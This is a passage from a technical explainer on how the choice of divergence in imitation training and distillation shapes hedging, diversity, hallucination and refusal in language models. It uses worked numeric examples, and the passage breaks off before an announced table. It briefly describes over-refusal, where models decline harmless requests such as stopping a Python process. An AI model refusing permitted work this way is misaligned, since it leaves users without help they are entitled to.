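# How the choice of divergence shapes hedging, diversity and refusal in imitation-trained models

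## Imitation training and the behaviours at stake

Imitation training teaches a machine-learning model to behave like a demonstrator, which can be a person, a dataset or another model. Developers of large language models use it at nearly every stage. They train a new model to continue text that people wrote, then to reproduce good answers to questions, and often to copy a larger model. Each time, a number called the loss measures how far the model in training, the student, is from the demonstrator, and training adjusts the student to reduce this number. The losses discussed here are based on divergences, which measure how different two probability distributions are.

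Developers can choose among several divergences. If the student can copy the demonstrator exactly, the choice hardly affects where it should end up, because the common divergences all reach zero only when the two distributions are equal. Most students cannot, because they are smaller than the model they copy or lack something the demonstrator knew. The choice of divergence then affects how the student differs from the demonstrator. Its output might be more or less varied, and it might make things up more often, be overconfident, or refuse too readily.

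### From tokens to whole responses

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "learning" may be a single token but more often splits into "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). At every step, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model then draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

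Write x for the prompt, y for the response, and cₜ for the context at step t, meaning the prompt plus every token written before that step. The student's probability for the whole response is then a product:

q(y | x) = q(y₁ | c₁) × q(y₂ | c₂) × q(y₃ | c₃) × …

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, use the prompt "What is the color of the sky?" and the response "The color of the sky is blue". Suppose a student model gives probability 0.9 to each of the first six words and 0.7 to "blue". The whole response then has a probability of about 0.37, and the remaining 0.63 is spread over the other responses the student could write, from "Blue." to something false. A response of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability even when every word is natural.

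The demonstrator also has a distribution, p(y | x), even when the demonstrator is human, since ten experts will give ten different answers to the same question. In practice, a human demonstrator differs from a teacher (a demonstrator that is itself a model) mainly in what a developer can observe. Both supply samples, but a developer who can run the teacher can also see the probability it gives to any token in any context.

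### Why fine-tuning on demonstrations minimises forward KL

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a set of prompts with demonstrated responses and trains the student to maximise the average of log q(y | x), the log-probability it assigns to each demonstrated response y given its prompt x. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, so the student is trained to predict "The" from the question, then "color" from the question and "The", and so on.

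This loss has a divergence inside it. The forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or forward KL, is the average of log(p/q) over the demonstrator's outputs. With the sums running over all possible responses y:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y | x) log [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ]

= Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x) − Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x)

= −(entropy of the demonstrator) − (average log q over the demonstrator's responses)

The entropy in the last line measures how spread out the demonstrator's own answers are, and it doesn't depend on the student's parameters. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the final average, which is what SFT does. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rearranges the same identity to show that the cross-entropy loss equals the demonstrator's entropy plus the forward KL. Even a perfect student's loss therefore equals the demonstrator's entropy rather than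 zero. In practice, the training loss only estimates the cross-entropy, because a real dataset holds a finite sample of responses.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that the identity holds for pretraining on internet text as well as for fine-tuning, with the text as samples from an implicit teacher.

A developer who fine-tunes on demonstrations has chosen forward KL, knowingly or not. Reverse KL is harder to use because it averages over the student's own outputs and needs the demonstrator's probability for each one, which a file of human-written answers does not contain. Sun and van der Schaar work around this by training a second model to tell demonstrations from student outputs, then using its predictions to estimate the ratio between the demonstrator's and student's probabilities. They also note that such adversarial training has a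 reputation for being unstable and compute-intensive.

### Distillation from a teacher with readable probabilities

The form of distillation relevant here removes this obstacle by training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. After "The color of the sky is", a teacher might give 0.7 to "blue", 0.2 to "grey" and the rest to other words. A single sampled demonstration would include only one of these words, but distillation gives the student the probabilities for all of them, which Lambert describes as training on soft labels. A developer can then use these probabilities to compute forward KL, reverse KL or anything in between.

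Computing the full list at every position takes a lot of memory, so some versions use less. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that uses only the token the student sampled, which is the most common version in earlier work, and another that compares the two models on a short list of candidate tokens. The technique is now common in industry. Lambert names Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models trained with recent forms of it.

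### Which divergence, and on whose text

Distillation requires choosing which divergence to use at each token and which text to compute it on. These two choices are easy to confuse. Training is off-policy if the teacher generates the responses and on-policy if the student does. In both cases, the teacher's probabilities are the target at each position.

The source of the text matters because a student trained only on the teacher's writing gets no training on text containing its own mistakes. In use, one slightly odd word produces a context unlike anything in training, which makes another odd word more likely. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A classic result in imitation learning, for agents that choose single actions, shows that accumulated loss can grow with the square of the sequence length under off-policy training, but only linearly when an expert corrects the learner along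 the learner's own path. Lambert warns that this result is only an analogy for language models, not a guarantee. On-policy text also takes more compute, since the student has to keep generating new responses, whereas a developer can generate the teacher's once and reuse them.

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) arranges the combinations in a grid. DAgger, the imitation-learning algorithm in which an expert corrects the learner, is in the lower left cell.

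| Who writes the text | Forward KL at each token | Reverse KL at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (off-policy) | SFT on teacher outputs, soft-label distillation | Similar to reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset |
| Student (on-policy) | Similar to DAgger | Standard on-policy distillation |

Most practice sits in two of the four cells, the upper left and the lower right, because choosing a sequence-level divergence, one that compares distributions over whole responses, also determines whether the teacher or the student writes the text. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so the log-ratio for a response is a sum of log-ratios for its tokens. Forward KL averages that sum over the teacher's responses. The term for step t depends only on the context and the token at that step, so later tokens average out, leaving the forward KL between the two next-token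 distributions in contexts that the teacher wrote. Reverse KL averages over the student's responses, so by the same argument it reduces to token-level reverse KL in contexts that the student wrote.

A token-level loss sums a divergence between next-token distributions at each position in a text. The text can come from any source, so every combination of text source and divergence is a legitimate objective. Ordinary SFT and ordinary on-policy distillation differ in both, so an experiment that only compares these two methods cannot separate the effects. When Zucchet and Linderman varied the text source and the divergence separately, the divergence had the larger effect on the student's entropy.

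In on-policy training, updating the student also changes the contexts it will generate. The full gradient of the sequence-level loss includes a term for this effect, which credits each token with the later disagreement with the teacher that it leads to. Most implementations treat the sampled text as fixed and drop that term. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that dropping it biases the gradient for sequence-level reverse KL but gives a much tighter bound on worst-case variance.

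The term that the shortcut drops can harm training. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) prove in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* that it pulls the student towards tokens after which student and teacher already agree, however little probability the teacher gives those tokens. In their example, the student must learn to turn left at every step down a binary tree of depth L. The teacher almost always turns left, unless the first turn was wrong, in which case it chooses every later turn at random. An untrained student chooses every turn at random, so it agrees with the teacher perfectly after a wrong first turn. A single sequence-level update moves nearly all the student's probability onto that wrong turn, and recovery takes a number of updates exponential in L². Token-level losses solve the task in roughly L ln L updates. The bias can help when the tokens it favours also lead to correct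 answers. Refusals are short and formulaic, so they are also easy for student and teacher to agree on.

### Two reasons a student falls short

A student model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the demonstrator. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) name two ways this can happen.

The student may have too little capacity to match the distribution it is trained to imitate. A model with half a billion parameters cannot represent every distinction that a model fifty times larger can, and no model fully captures the distribution of all text on the internet.

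The student may also lack information that the teacher has. Suppose a doctor writes example answers after looking at a patient's scan, and the student sees only the patient's question. The doctor's answers follow p(y | x, z), where z is the scan, while the student has to produce q(y | x). No function of x alone can equal p(y | x, z) for every z, however many parameters the student has. Researchers call z privileged information. Some recent distillation methods create it deliberately by giving the teacher a hint or a worked solution that the student will not have.

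Rohatgi and colleagues note that next-token training with the log loss gives an error bound that does not grow with response length when the student's model class contains the demonstrator. This can fail under misspecification, when the class does not contain the demonstrator. They measure error with the squared Hellinger distance, where the Hellinger distance is a bounded measure of how far apart two distributions are. They construct misspecified problems where the class contains a model at a squared distance of only ε² from the demonstrator, but training returns one whose squared distance grows in proportion to length. At ε² = 0.0001 and a thousand tokens, the error is of the order of 0.1. They also prove that any loss that sums per-token terms has some growth of this kind in the worst case, even with on-policy data. A better choice of divergence can change which approximation to the demonstrator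 the student learns, but it can't guarantee the best one available.

Differences between divergences can also appear without misspecification, if the student starts far from the demonstrator and training stops early. These differences vanish near a perfect match, where Zucchet and Linderman show that forward and reverse KL have almost the same gradient.

### The behaviours

Diversity is how much a student's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. Asked fifty times for a cat's name, one student might offer thirty different names while another offers "Luna" almost every time. Entropy is the usual proxy for diversity because it is easy to compute. For a choice between two tokens, it is 0.69 (in natural-log units) when each has probability 0.5, and 0.06 when one has probability 0.99. Entropy is an imperfect proxy because it is also high when a student rewords a single idea fifty times.

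A hallucination is a fluent response that states something false or unsupported. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong, when asked for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers behind the work. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes such errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from responses that are unfaithful to material the user supplied, such as a summary that adds a date missing from the document.

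Spreading and hedging need different names because a student can do either without the other. In the dissertation example, the chatbot spread its probability over several titles but worded each answer without doubt. Hedging means putting the uncertainty into words, as in "I think it was about machine learning, but I'm not sure of the title."

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a student attaches 80 per cent confidence to a hundred answers and about eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. The confidence may appear in the wording or only in the token probabilities.

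Abstention is declining to answer for lack of knowledge, as in "I don't know what the dissertation was called." *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, uses the term more broadly to include expressions of uncertainty and refusals on grounds of harm. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing losses because a demonstrator says "I don't know" because of a gap in knowledge, but "I won't help with that" because of a rule about conduct. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) makes the same distinction among refusals.

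*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of refusal using matched prompts. A request for the phone number of a person who does not exist calls for "I don't know", while a nearly identical request about a real private individual calls for "I won't". In the six models examined, the two kinds of refusal shared a good deal of their internal mechanism. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals from a model's internal activations also detected knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, though one trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy. Training that changes one kind of refusal may well change the other.

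A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request as if it were harmful. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", a question about a video game, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. In both, the word "kill" sets off the refusal.

A false title, a hedge, an "I don't know" and a refusal are all strings of tokens, and the probabilities of all possible strings must sum to one. No divergence has a separate term for any of these behaviours. Suppose a demonstrator knows the title of Kalai's dissertation and always gives it, but the student model has no information about it. The student can spread its probability over many plausible titles, concentrate it on one, or move it to "I don't know", which this demonstrator never writes. Each option incurs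 a penalty that depends on the divergence.

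## The divergences and what each one punishes

All the measures compared here come from one formula. An f-divergence takes the ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the student's for each outcome, passes it through a function f, and averages the results over the student's distribution:

D(p‖q) = Σ q(y) f(u), where u = p(y) / q(y)

The function f, called the generator, must be convex, so its graph never bends downwards. It must also equal zero at u = 1, so that an outcome adds no penalty when the two probabilities agree. A ratio above 1 means that the student gives the outcome too little probability (missing mass), and a ratio below 1 means too much (surplus mass). Generators differ in how heavily they penalize each.

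The generator f(u) = u log u gives forward KL, because q × (p/q) log(p/q) is p log(p/q). The generator f(u) = −log u gives q log(q/p), the terms of reverse KL. Adding a multiple of u − 1 to a generator leaves the divergence unchanged, because q(u − 1) is p − q, which sums to zero over all outcomes. The table below therefore writes each generator in a form that gives no outcome a negative penalty. The last two columns give the penalty per unit of probability when the student never produces something the demonstrator does, and when the demonstrator never produces something the student does.

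| Divergence | Generator f(u) | Can it be infinite? | Cost of missing mass | Cost of surplus mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u − u + 1 | Yes | Infinite | 1 |
| Reverse KL | u − 1 − log u | Yes | 1 | Infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon (JS) | ½ [u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)] | No, at most 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Total variation (TV) | ½ × absolute value of (u − 1) | No, at most 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
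| Squared Hellinger | ½ (√u − 1)² | No, at most 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | Yes | Infinite | 1 |
| Alpha family | (u^α − αu + α − 1) / (α(α − 1)) | Only if α ≤ 0 or α ≥ 1 | 1/(1 − α) if α < 1, otherwise infinite | 1/α if α > 0, otherwise infinite |

The alpha family connects most of the other rows. Forward KL is its limit as α approaches 1, and reverse KL is its limit as α approaches 0. Setting α = ½ gives four times the squared Hellinger distance, and α = 2 gives half the chi-squared divergence.

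A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the practical concern is how fast the penalty grows as the student's probability shrinks. Each tenfold drop in that probability adds about 2.3 (the natural log of 10) times the demonstrator's probability under forward KL, but multiplies the penalty by roughly ten under chi-squared.

Bounded divergences have the opposite problem on long text, where they approach their maximum while KL keeps adding up. Suppose the student and teacher differ by a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 at every token, independently. Over a thousand tokens, the squared distance between their distributions over whole responses is 0.99996 out of a possible 1, so a worse student could score only slightly higher. This is one reason to apply bounded divergences token by token.

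An f-divergence also ignores what the outcomes mean. If a student outputs "gray" where the teacher outputs "grey", the penalty is the same as for "green", given the same probabilities. *WASD* (2026), which proposes a method based on the Wasserstein distance instead, notes that most distillation methods for language models compare only the probabilities at matching positions in the vocabulary. Any effect an f-divergence has on hallucination or refusal must therefore come from how likely the demonstrator was to produce the words involved.

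### One demonstrator, two students

Suppose the demonstrator completes "The color of the sky is" with "blue" 60 per cent of the time, "grey" 39 per cent and "green" 1 per cent. The spread student gives these words probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so it produces "green" 20 times as often as the demonstrator does. The narrow student gives them 95, 4 and 1 per cent, so it produces "grey" only about a tenth as often as the demonstrator does.

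| Divergence from the demonstrator | Spread student | Narrow student | Closer student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.182 | 0.612 | Spread |
| Reverse KL | 0.429 | 0.345 | Narrow |
| JS | 0.058 | 0.102 | Spread |
| TV | 0.19 | 0.35 | Spread |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.066 | 0.110 | Spread |
| Chi-squared | 0.23 | 3.19 | Spread |

Each KL result depends mainly on one word. The narrow student's forward KL comes mostly from "grey", which contributes 0.39 × log(0.39/0.04) = 0.888. "Blue" subtracts 0.276 because the student says it more often than the demonstrator does. The spread student says "green" twenty times as often as the demonstrator, but forward KL weights that error by the demonstrator's probability of 0.01, so the word hardly affects the total.

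Reverse KL weights each error by the student's own probability. "Green" contributes 0.20 × log(0.20/0.01) = 0.599 to the spread student's total, and the other two words subtract only 0.170. The narrow student's underestimate of "grey" now has a weight of 0.04. Its total comes mainly from "blue", which contributes 0.95 × log(0.95/0.60) = 0.437.

JS compares each distribution with the average of the two, so no ratio inside its logarithms can exceed 2, and a single extreme ratio cannot dominate the total. TV is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, which is 0.19 for the spread student and 0.35 for the narrow one. The spread student does better on both measures because it has less probability in the wrong place. Neither measure favours spread in general. A milder narrow student, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01, would beat the spread student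 on every measure in the table, including reverse KL.

Like KL, chi-squared depends on direction. Dividing the squared differences by the demonstrator's probabilities instead of the student's gives 3.65 for the spread student and 0.52 for the narrow one, which reverses the ranking. In the alpha family, the ranking flips at an α of about 0.14, so in this example most values between reverse KL (α = 0) and forward KL (α = 1) rank the students as forward KL does.

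### What a developer needs to compute each one

Forward KL, the divergence behind SFT, needs only demonstrations. As Aboulalaâ explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the log loss is essentially the only loss that is both strictly proper and local. A strictly proper loss has its lowest expected value only when the model's distribution matches the true one. A local loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to the outcome that occurred. Locality matters for text because nobody can list every response a student might have written instead.

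Other f-divergences put the demonstrator's probability inside a function where samples alone do not reveal it. Reverse KL splits into two parts:

KL(q‖p) = −(average log p over the student's responses) − (entropy of the student)

The first part is low when the student writes text that is likely under the demonstrator, and the second is low when the student's answers vary. Only the first part needs the demonstrator's probabilities.

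A developer with only a dataset cannot use its frequencies as p for reverse KL. As Aboulalaâ notes, the empirical distribution gives zero probability to anything outside the corpus, so the reverse KL is infinite for any student that can write a new sentence.

Even with a teacher available, reverse KL over whole responses is awkward to minimize because the student's parameters determine which responses enter the average. ICLR Blogposts' *On LLM Knowledge Distillation* describes the usual remedy, a reinforcement-learning technique called policy gradients, which makes responses more or less likely according to a score. The difficulty disappears at a single token position, where a program can sum over the whole vocabulary.

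### Estimating a divergence from samples alone

Sun and van der Schaar's adversarial fine-tuning replaces the missing probabilities with a trained estimate of the ratio. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) does the same in imitation methods for robots and other agents, using a general technique for f-divergences.

The technique relies on a property of convex functions: each one is the upper envelope of its tangent lines. The tangent with slope t has height t·u − f*(t) at the point u, where f* is the convex conjugate of f, and f(u) is the largest of these heights. Now let a second model, the critic, choose a slope φ(y) for every outcome. A badly chosen slope can only give a value that is too low, so

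D(p‖q) ≥ (average of φ(y) over the demonstrator's outputs) − (average of f*(φ(y)) over the student's outputs)

Neither average contains p(y), so samples are enough to estimate both. The two sides are equal when φ(y) is the slope of f at the true ratio p(y)/q(y). Training the critic to maximize the right-hand side therefore teaches it the ratio.

For reverse KL, with f(u) = −log u, the conjugate is −1 − log(−t) and the best critic outputs −q/p. For the spread student above, it outputs −0.83 for "blue", −0.77 for "grey" and −20 for "green". The two averages are −1 and −1.43, and their difference is the correct 0.43. If the critic's output could not go below −10, the estimate would fall to 0.39.

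Training alternates between updating the critic to raise the estimate on fresh samples and updating the student to lower it. For JS, the critic is effectively a classifier that predicts whether each sample came from the demonstrator or the student, as in a generative adversarial network.

A student that minimises a lower bound can reduce it either by approaching the demonstrator or by finding outputs that the critic misjudges. In small test problems, Ke and colleagues found that the estimates for forward KL and JS were often far below the true values for the students those estimates ranked best. For reverse KL, the slope of the generator, −1/u, is unbounded as u approaches zero, and they warn that learning it may take exponentially many samples.

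On simulated robots, Ke and colleagues found that both their reverse KL and JS versions also got stuck at saddle points, where neither player can improve with a small change. Training converged reliably only when they added some of the task's true reward, which pure imitation would not have, with a weight of 0.2. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) clipped the critic's outputs to between −10 and 10 and penalised steep gradients. They credit these measures, together with careful tuning, for making training work.

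Ghasemipour and colleagues also argue that the standard procedure cannot work for forward KL, but this seems too strong. With a perfect critic, the student's reward for each output is p/q, which always averages 1 over the student's own outputs, so they conclude that the student gets no signal. However, the average stays at 1 only if the critic is updated at the same moment as the student. If the critic is fixed during the student's update, as in the alternating procedure, the gradient is the average gradient of log q over the demonstrator's outputs, the same as in ordinary SFT. The reward can still be extremely noisy, because p/q is huge for outputs that the demonstrator produces but the student almost never does.

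### Which imitation methods minimise which divergence

Both groups used this framework to sort existing imitation-learning methods by divergence. They describe an agent that picks an action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

| Method | How it trains | Ke and colleagues | Ghasemipour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Predicts the expert's action in states the expert visited, like SFT | Forward KL | Forward KL between actions, in the expert's states |
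| GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) | Rewards the student for fooling a classifier | JS | JS, minus a bonus for entropy |
| DAgger | Asks the expert for the right action in states the student visited | An upper bound on TV | Forward KL between actions, in states gathered over earlier rounds |
| AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) | Like GAIL, but with log(p/q) as the reward | Not classified | Reverse KL |

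The two entries for DAgger are compatible. Ke and colleagues show that the TV between whole trajectories is at most the number of steps times the square root of DAgger's training loss, which is the average forward KL per step. A DAgger student with zero loss therefore has zero TV as well. If the loss cannot reach zero, reducing it is only guaranteed to lower the upper bound on TV, so the student with the lowest loss may not have the lowest TV.

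The methods in the table differ in more than their divergence. GAIL and AIRL match how often the student visits each state as well as what it does there, while behaviour cloning matches only the actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues separated the effect of matching states from the effect of the divergence by building a forward KL version of AIRL. With four demonstrations of a simulated running robot, behaviour cloning averaged −62, AIRL 8,043 and the forward KL version 7,924. The large gain over cloning came from matching states, and the direction of KL made little difference. The experiment was a weak test of direction, though, because the expert was trained by reinforcement learning and not chosen for having several distinct ways of doing the task. The researchers say a proper test would need demonstrations with more than one mode, or peak.

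### Why the choice fades near a perfect match

Convexity explains why every divergence in the table has the same minimum. If f is convex, the average of f(u) is at least f of the average of u. The average of u over the student's distribution is Σ q × (p/q) = 1, and f(1) = 0, so the divergence cannot be negative. For all these generators, the divergence is zero only if u is 1 everywhere, which means p = q.

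Near that minimum, the smooth divergences also have the same shape. Write the ratio as u = 1 + e, with e small. Expanding f around 1 gives

D(p‖q) ≈ f(1) + f′(1) × (average of e) + ½ f″(1) × (average of e²)

The first term is zero by definition, and the second is zero because e averages to zero over the student's distribution. Only the average squared error in the ratio remains, multiplied by a constant. The constant f″(1) is 1 for both directions of KL and for the whole alpha family, ¼ for JS and squared Hellinger, and 2 for chi-squared. A constant factor acts like a change in the learning rate and does not affect which way the student moves.

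If a third student gives the three colours probabilities of 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01, its forward and reverse KL from the demonstrator are almost equal, at 0.000210 and 0.000211. TV behaves differently for small errors because its generator has a kink at 1 and so has no second derivative there. Halving a small error halves TV but cuts the other divergences to about a quarter.

Zucchet and Linderman make this argument for f-divergences in general and add that it holds for any text used to compute the losses, provided the source of the text stays fixed during training. The choice of divergence can therefore matter only while the student's distribution differs substantially from the demonstrator's.

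### Do the usual labels apply to distillation?

Textbooks call forward KL mean-seeking or mode-covering because a limited student trained with it stretches to cover all the demonstrator's peaks. They call reverse KL mode-seeking because such a student settles on one peak. *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither label applies to language models, because the labels come from fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. That setup assumes continuous distributions and a student with only one peak, but a softmax over a vocabulary is discrete and can have any number of peaks.

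Their proof looks at the gradient for the score that the student gives token j, before the softmax:

- Forward KL: qⱼ − pⱼ
- Reverse KL: qⱼ × [log(qⱼ/pⱼ) − KL(q‖p)]

The student stops changing when the gradient is zero for every token. For forward KL, that requires q = p. For reverse KL, log(qⱼ/pⱼ) must be the same for all tokens, so q is a constant multiple of p, and the constant must be 1 because both sum to one. In toy runs of 200 epochs (passes over the training data), students trained with either loss converged to the teacher's distribution, whatever its shape.

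In a 250-epoch run, however, Wu and colleagues found that forward KL fitted the teacher's likely tokens (the head) first, while reverse KL fitted the unlikely ones (the tail) first. This happens because the two divergences have different gradients. For the spread student's surplus of "green", the gradient's size is 0.19 under forward KL and 0.51 under reverse KL, so reverse KL removes the surplus faster. For the narrow student's missing "grey", the sizes are 0.35 and 0.10. If that student's probability for "grey" had fallen to 0.0001, with the difference going to "blue", the size would still be 0.39 under forward KL but less than 0.001 under reverse KL. Reverse KL has the same optimum as forward KL, but it gives a student very little help in recovering a good answer it has nearly dropped.

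The proof is correct for a student that can set the scores in each context independently. A real network computes the scores for all contexts from the same parameters, and training stops when the combined gradient for those parameters is zero. Suppose a student computes the same scores for two contexts, and the teacher always outputs "blue" in one and "grey" in the other. Under forward KL, the gradients from the two contexts cancel when the student gives each word a probability of one half. Training stops there, although the student matches the teacher in neither context. When contexts conflict like this, the two KL directions can produce different students.

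Whether the student can match the target matters more than whether the target is continuous or how many peaks it has. The article from ICLR Blogposts fits a mixture of two bell curves, a continuous target, with a student that is also a mixture of two. Both directions of KL recover the target, forward KL after about 100 steps and reverse KL after about 350. The colour example is discrete, but a developer restricted to the spread and narrow students would still choose differently under the two losses. Ke and colleagues found the same split in a problem with three discrete actions and a restricted set of students.

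*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same objection for full-sized models. It says that the equivalence needs enough student capacity and exact optimisation, which distillation rarely has, and it attributes reverse KL's advantage to concentrating learning on the teacher's dominant modes. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that reverse KL focuses on the tail first, because probability removed from the tail has to go somewhere else.

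Wu and colleagues' experiments on real models don't meet the conditions of their proof. They trained for 10 or 20 epochs, and the students stayed far from their teachers. On the largest test set, a GPT-2 student with 120 million parameters scored 19.27 with forward KL and 19.35 with reverse KL on Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Its teacher, more than ten times larger, scored 31.61. The averages also hide differences between tasks, which would not exist if the forward-KL and reverse-KL students had both reached the shared optimum. For a student with 1.1 billion parameters, forward KL did better on questions answered from a supplied passage (27.46 against 23.99), while reverse KL did better on brainstorming (19.40 against 15.59).

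Similar benchmark scores are also weak evidence that the divergences produce the same behaviour. ICLR Blogposts' comparison distilled a 7-billion-parameter model into one with 1.5 billion parameters and reported Rouge-L scores of 0.346 for forward KL and 0.341 for reverse KL. In both runs, half the loss was ordinary SFT, so the reverse KL student was trained partly on forward KL. Rouge-L measures overlap with one reference answer, not how varied a student's answers are or how often it answers "I don't know".

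## When the model lacks the capacity to match the demonstrator

A student that is too small to match its demonstrator must make errors, and the divergence determines which errors training penalizes least. In the simplest case, the demonstrator's distribution has two peaks and the student's has one. Suppose the demonstrator tosses a fair coin to choose between two bell curves, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and then draws a number from the chosen curve. The student is a single bell curve, so training can adjust only its mean μ and standard deviation σ.

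### One bell curve and two peaks

Forward KL training minimises the average of −log q over the demonstrator's numbers. For a bell curve, this is

log σ + (average of (x − μ)²) / (2σ²) + a constant

The average squared distance is smallest when μ equals the demonstrator's mean, and the whole expression is then smallest when σ² equals the demonstrator's variance. Here the mean is 0 and the variance is 1 + 3² = 10. The best student therefore peaks at 0, in the valley between the demonstrator's two peaks. About 25 per cent of its numbers fall between −1 and 1, compared with 2.3 per cent of the demonstrator's.

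That student has a reverse KL of 0.94, because many of its numbers fall in the valley or far outside the peaks, where the demonstrator's almost never do. A student that copies only the right-hand peak does better, at 0.69. The demonstrator puts only half its outputs on that peak, so the student's density there is twice as high, and log 2 is 0.69. The best curve centred on the valley has a standard deviation of 2.7 and scores 0.84, so copying a single peak is the overall optimum. However, small changes to the centred curve make it worse, so a student that starts near it will stay there.

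Reverse KL can also favour covering both peaks when the valley between them is shallow. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, fitted one bell curve to a mixture of two by minimising reverse KL, and the fitted curve spread across both peaks and the valley. If the centres in the example move in to −2.5 and 2.5, copying one peak still gives a reverse KL of 0.67, but the best curve centred between them now gives only 0.48. As the peaks move further apart and the valley deepens, the reverse KL from covering both keeps growing. The reverse KL from copying one never exceeds log 2, even though it ignores half the demonstrator's outputs. For two equal peaks of this shape, the optimum switches from covering both to copying one when they are about 5.6 standard deviations apart. If the peaks are unequal, copying the larger one gives a lower reverse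 KL, at most 0.11 when it holds 90 per cent of the outputs.

Omura and colleagues attribute the spread to the entropy term in reverse KL, which rewards a student for varied output. Reducing that term's weight from 1 to 0.6 moved their fit onto one peak. The same weight works on the example with centres at −2.5 and 2.5, where the objective is now lower for one peak (1.21) than for the centred curve (1.38). However, the student becomes narrower than the peak it fits, with a standard deviation of 0.77. The reweighted objective is also no longer a divergence, so even a student that could copy the demonstrator exactly would not end up doing so.

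Language models can represent several peaks, but a small one may have a similar problem if its next word doesn't depend enough on what it has already written. Suppose a demonstrator writes "New York" or "Los Angeles" equally often, and the student's second word cannot depend on its first. Forward KL training gives each word a probability of one half in its position, so the student writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. These blends fall in the valley between the peaks, where the demonstrator's probability is zero. Writing them makes the reverse KL infinite, so reverse KL training produces a student that always names the same real city. Any modern model can use the previous word, but a small one may fail in this way when the words that have to agree are several paragraphs apart.

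### Passing an obstacle on either side

Ke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A student whose steering follows a single bell curve averages the two and drives into the obstacle. Ke and colleagues ran their tests on two much smaller problems instead.

In one example, the expert chooses between three actions, taking a and b equally often and never taking c. The student must adopt one of three policies: always a, always b, or a mixture that takes a and b with probability ε each and c the rest of the time. In the main setting ε is 0.28, so the mixture takes c 44 per cent of the time. The mixture's forward KL is log(0.5/0.28) = 0.58, while always a has an infinite forward KL because it never produces b. Reverse KL gives the opposite ranking, with 0.69 for always a and infinity for the mixture. JS narrowly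 favours the mixture, at 0.18 against 0.22 for always a.

Under JS, a single action scores better than the mixed policy when ε is below 0.25, which is when the mixed policy takes the forbidden action c more than half the time. Under forward KL, the mixed policy always scores better. Even at an ε of 0.01, when it takes c 98 per cent of the time, its forward KL is 3.9, while the single action's is infinite. Under reverse KL, the single action scores better unless ε reaches 0.5, where the mixture matches the expert exactly.

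The other problem is a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the centre. The expert goes round it on either side, and random noise affects both its choice of move and where the move leads. Ke and colleagues listed every policy the student could adopt and computed its exact divergence from the expert. The policy with the lowest reverse KL went round one side, while those with the lowest forward KL and JS steered between the two routes. They then trained students on both problems by policy gradients, using divergences estimated from samples, and got the same pattern.

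These problems are small enough for the researchers to rule out bad optimisation as the cause. But the results depend heavily on which policies are available to the student. The larger experiments on simulated robots do not test the point, because their demonstrations had only one mode.

Ke and colleagues argue that reverse KL is safer because a student that settles on one peak of the demonstrator's distribution fails predictably, by doing something we have already seen the demonstrator do. This is reassuring only if everything the demonstrator does is acceptable.

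### A robot that can only stack slowly

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a robot that can't match its human demonstrator. The human shows the robot how to stack blocks, succeeding in about 3 seconds in 95 per cent of trials. In the other 5 per cent, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the human does. Christiano argues that, under many natural definitions of imitation, the robot imitates the human best by failing every time.

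To put numbers on this, suppose the human stacks slowly once in a million trials. The table compares three robots.

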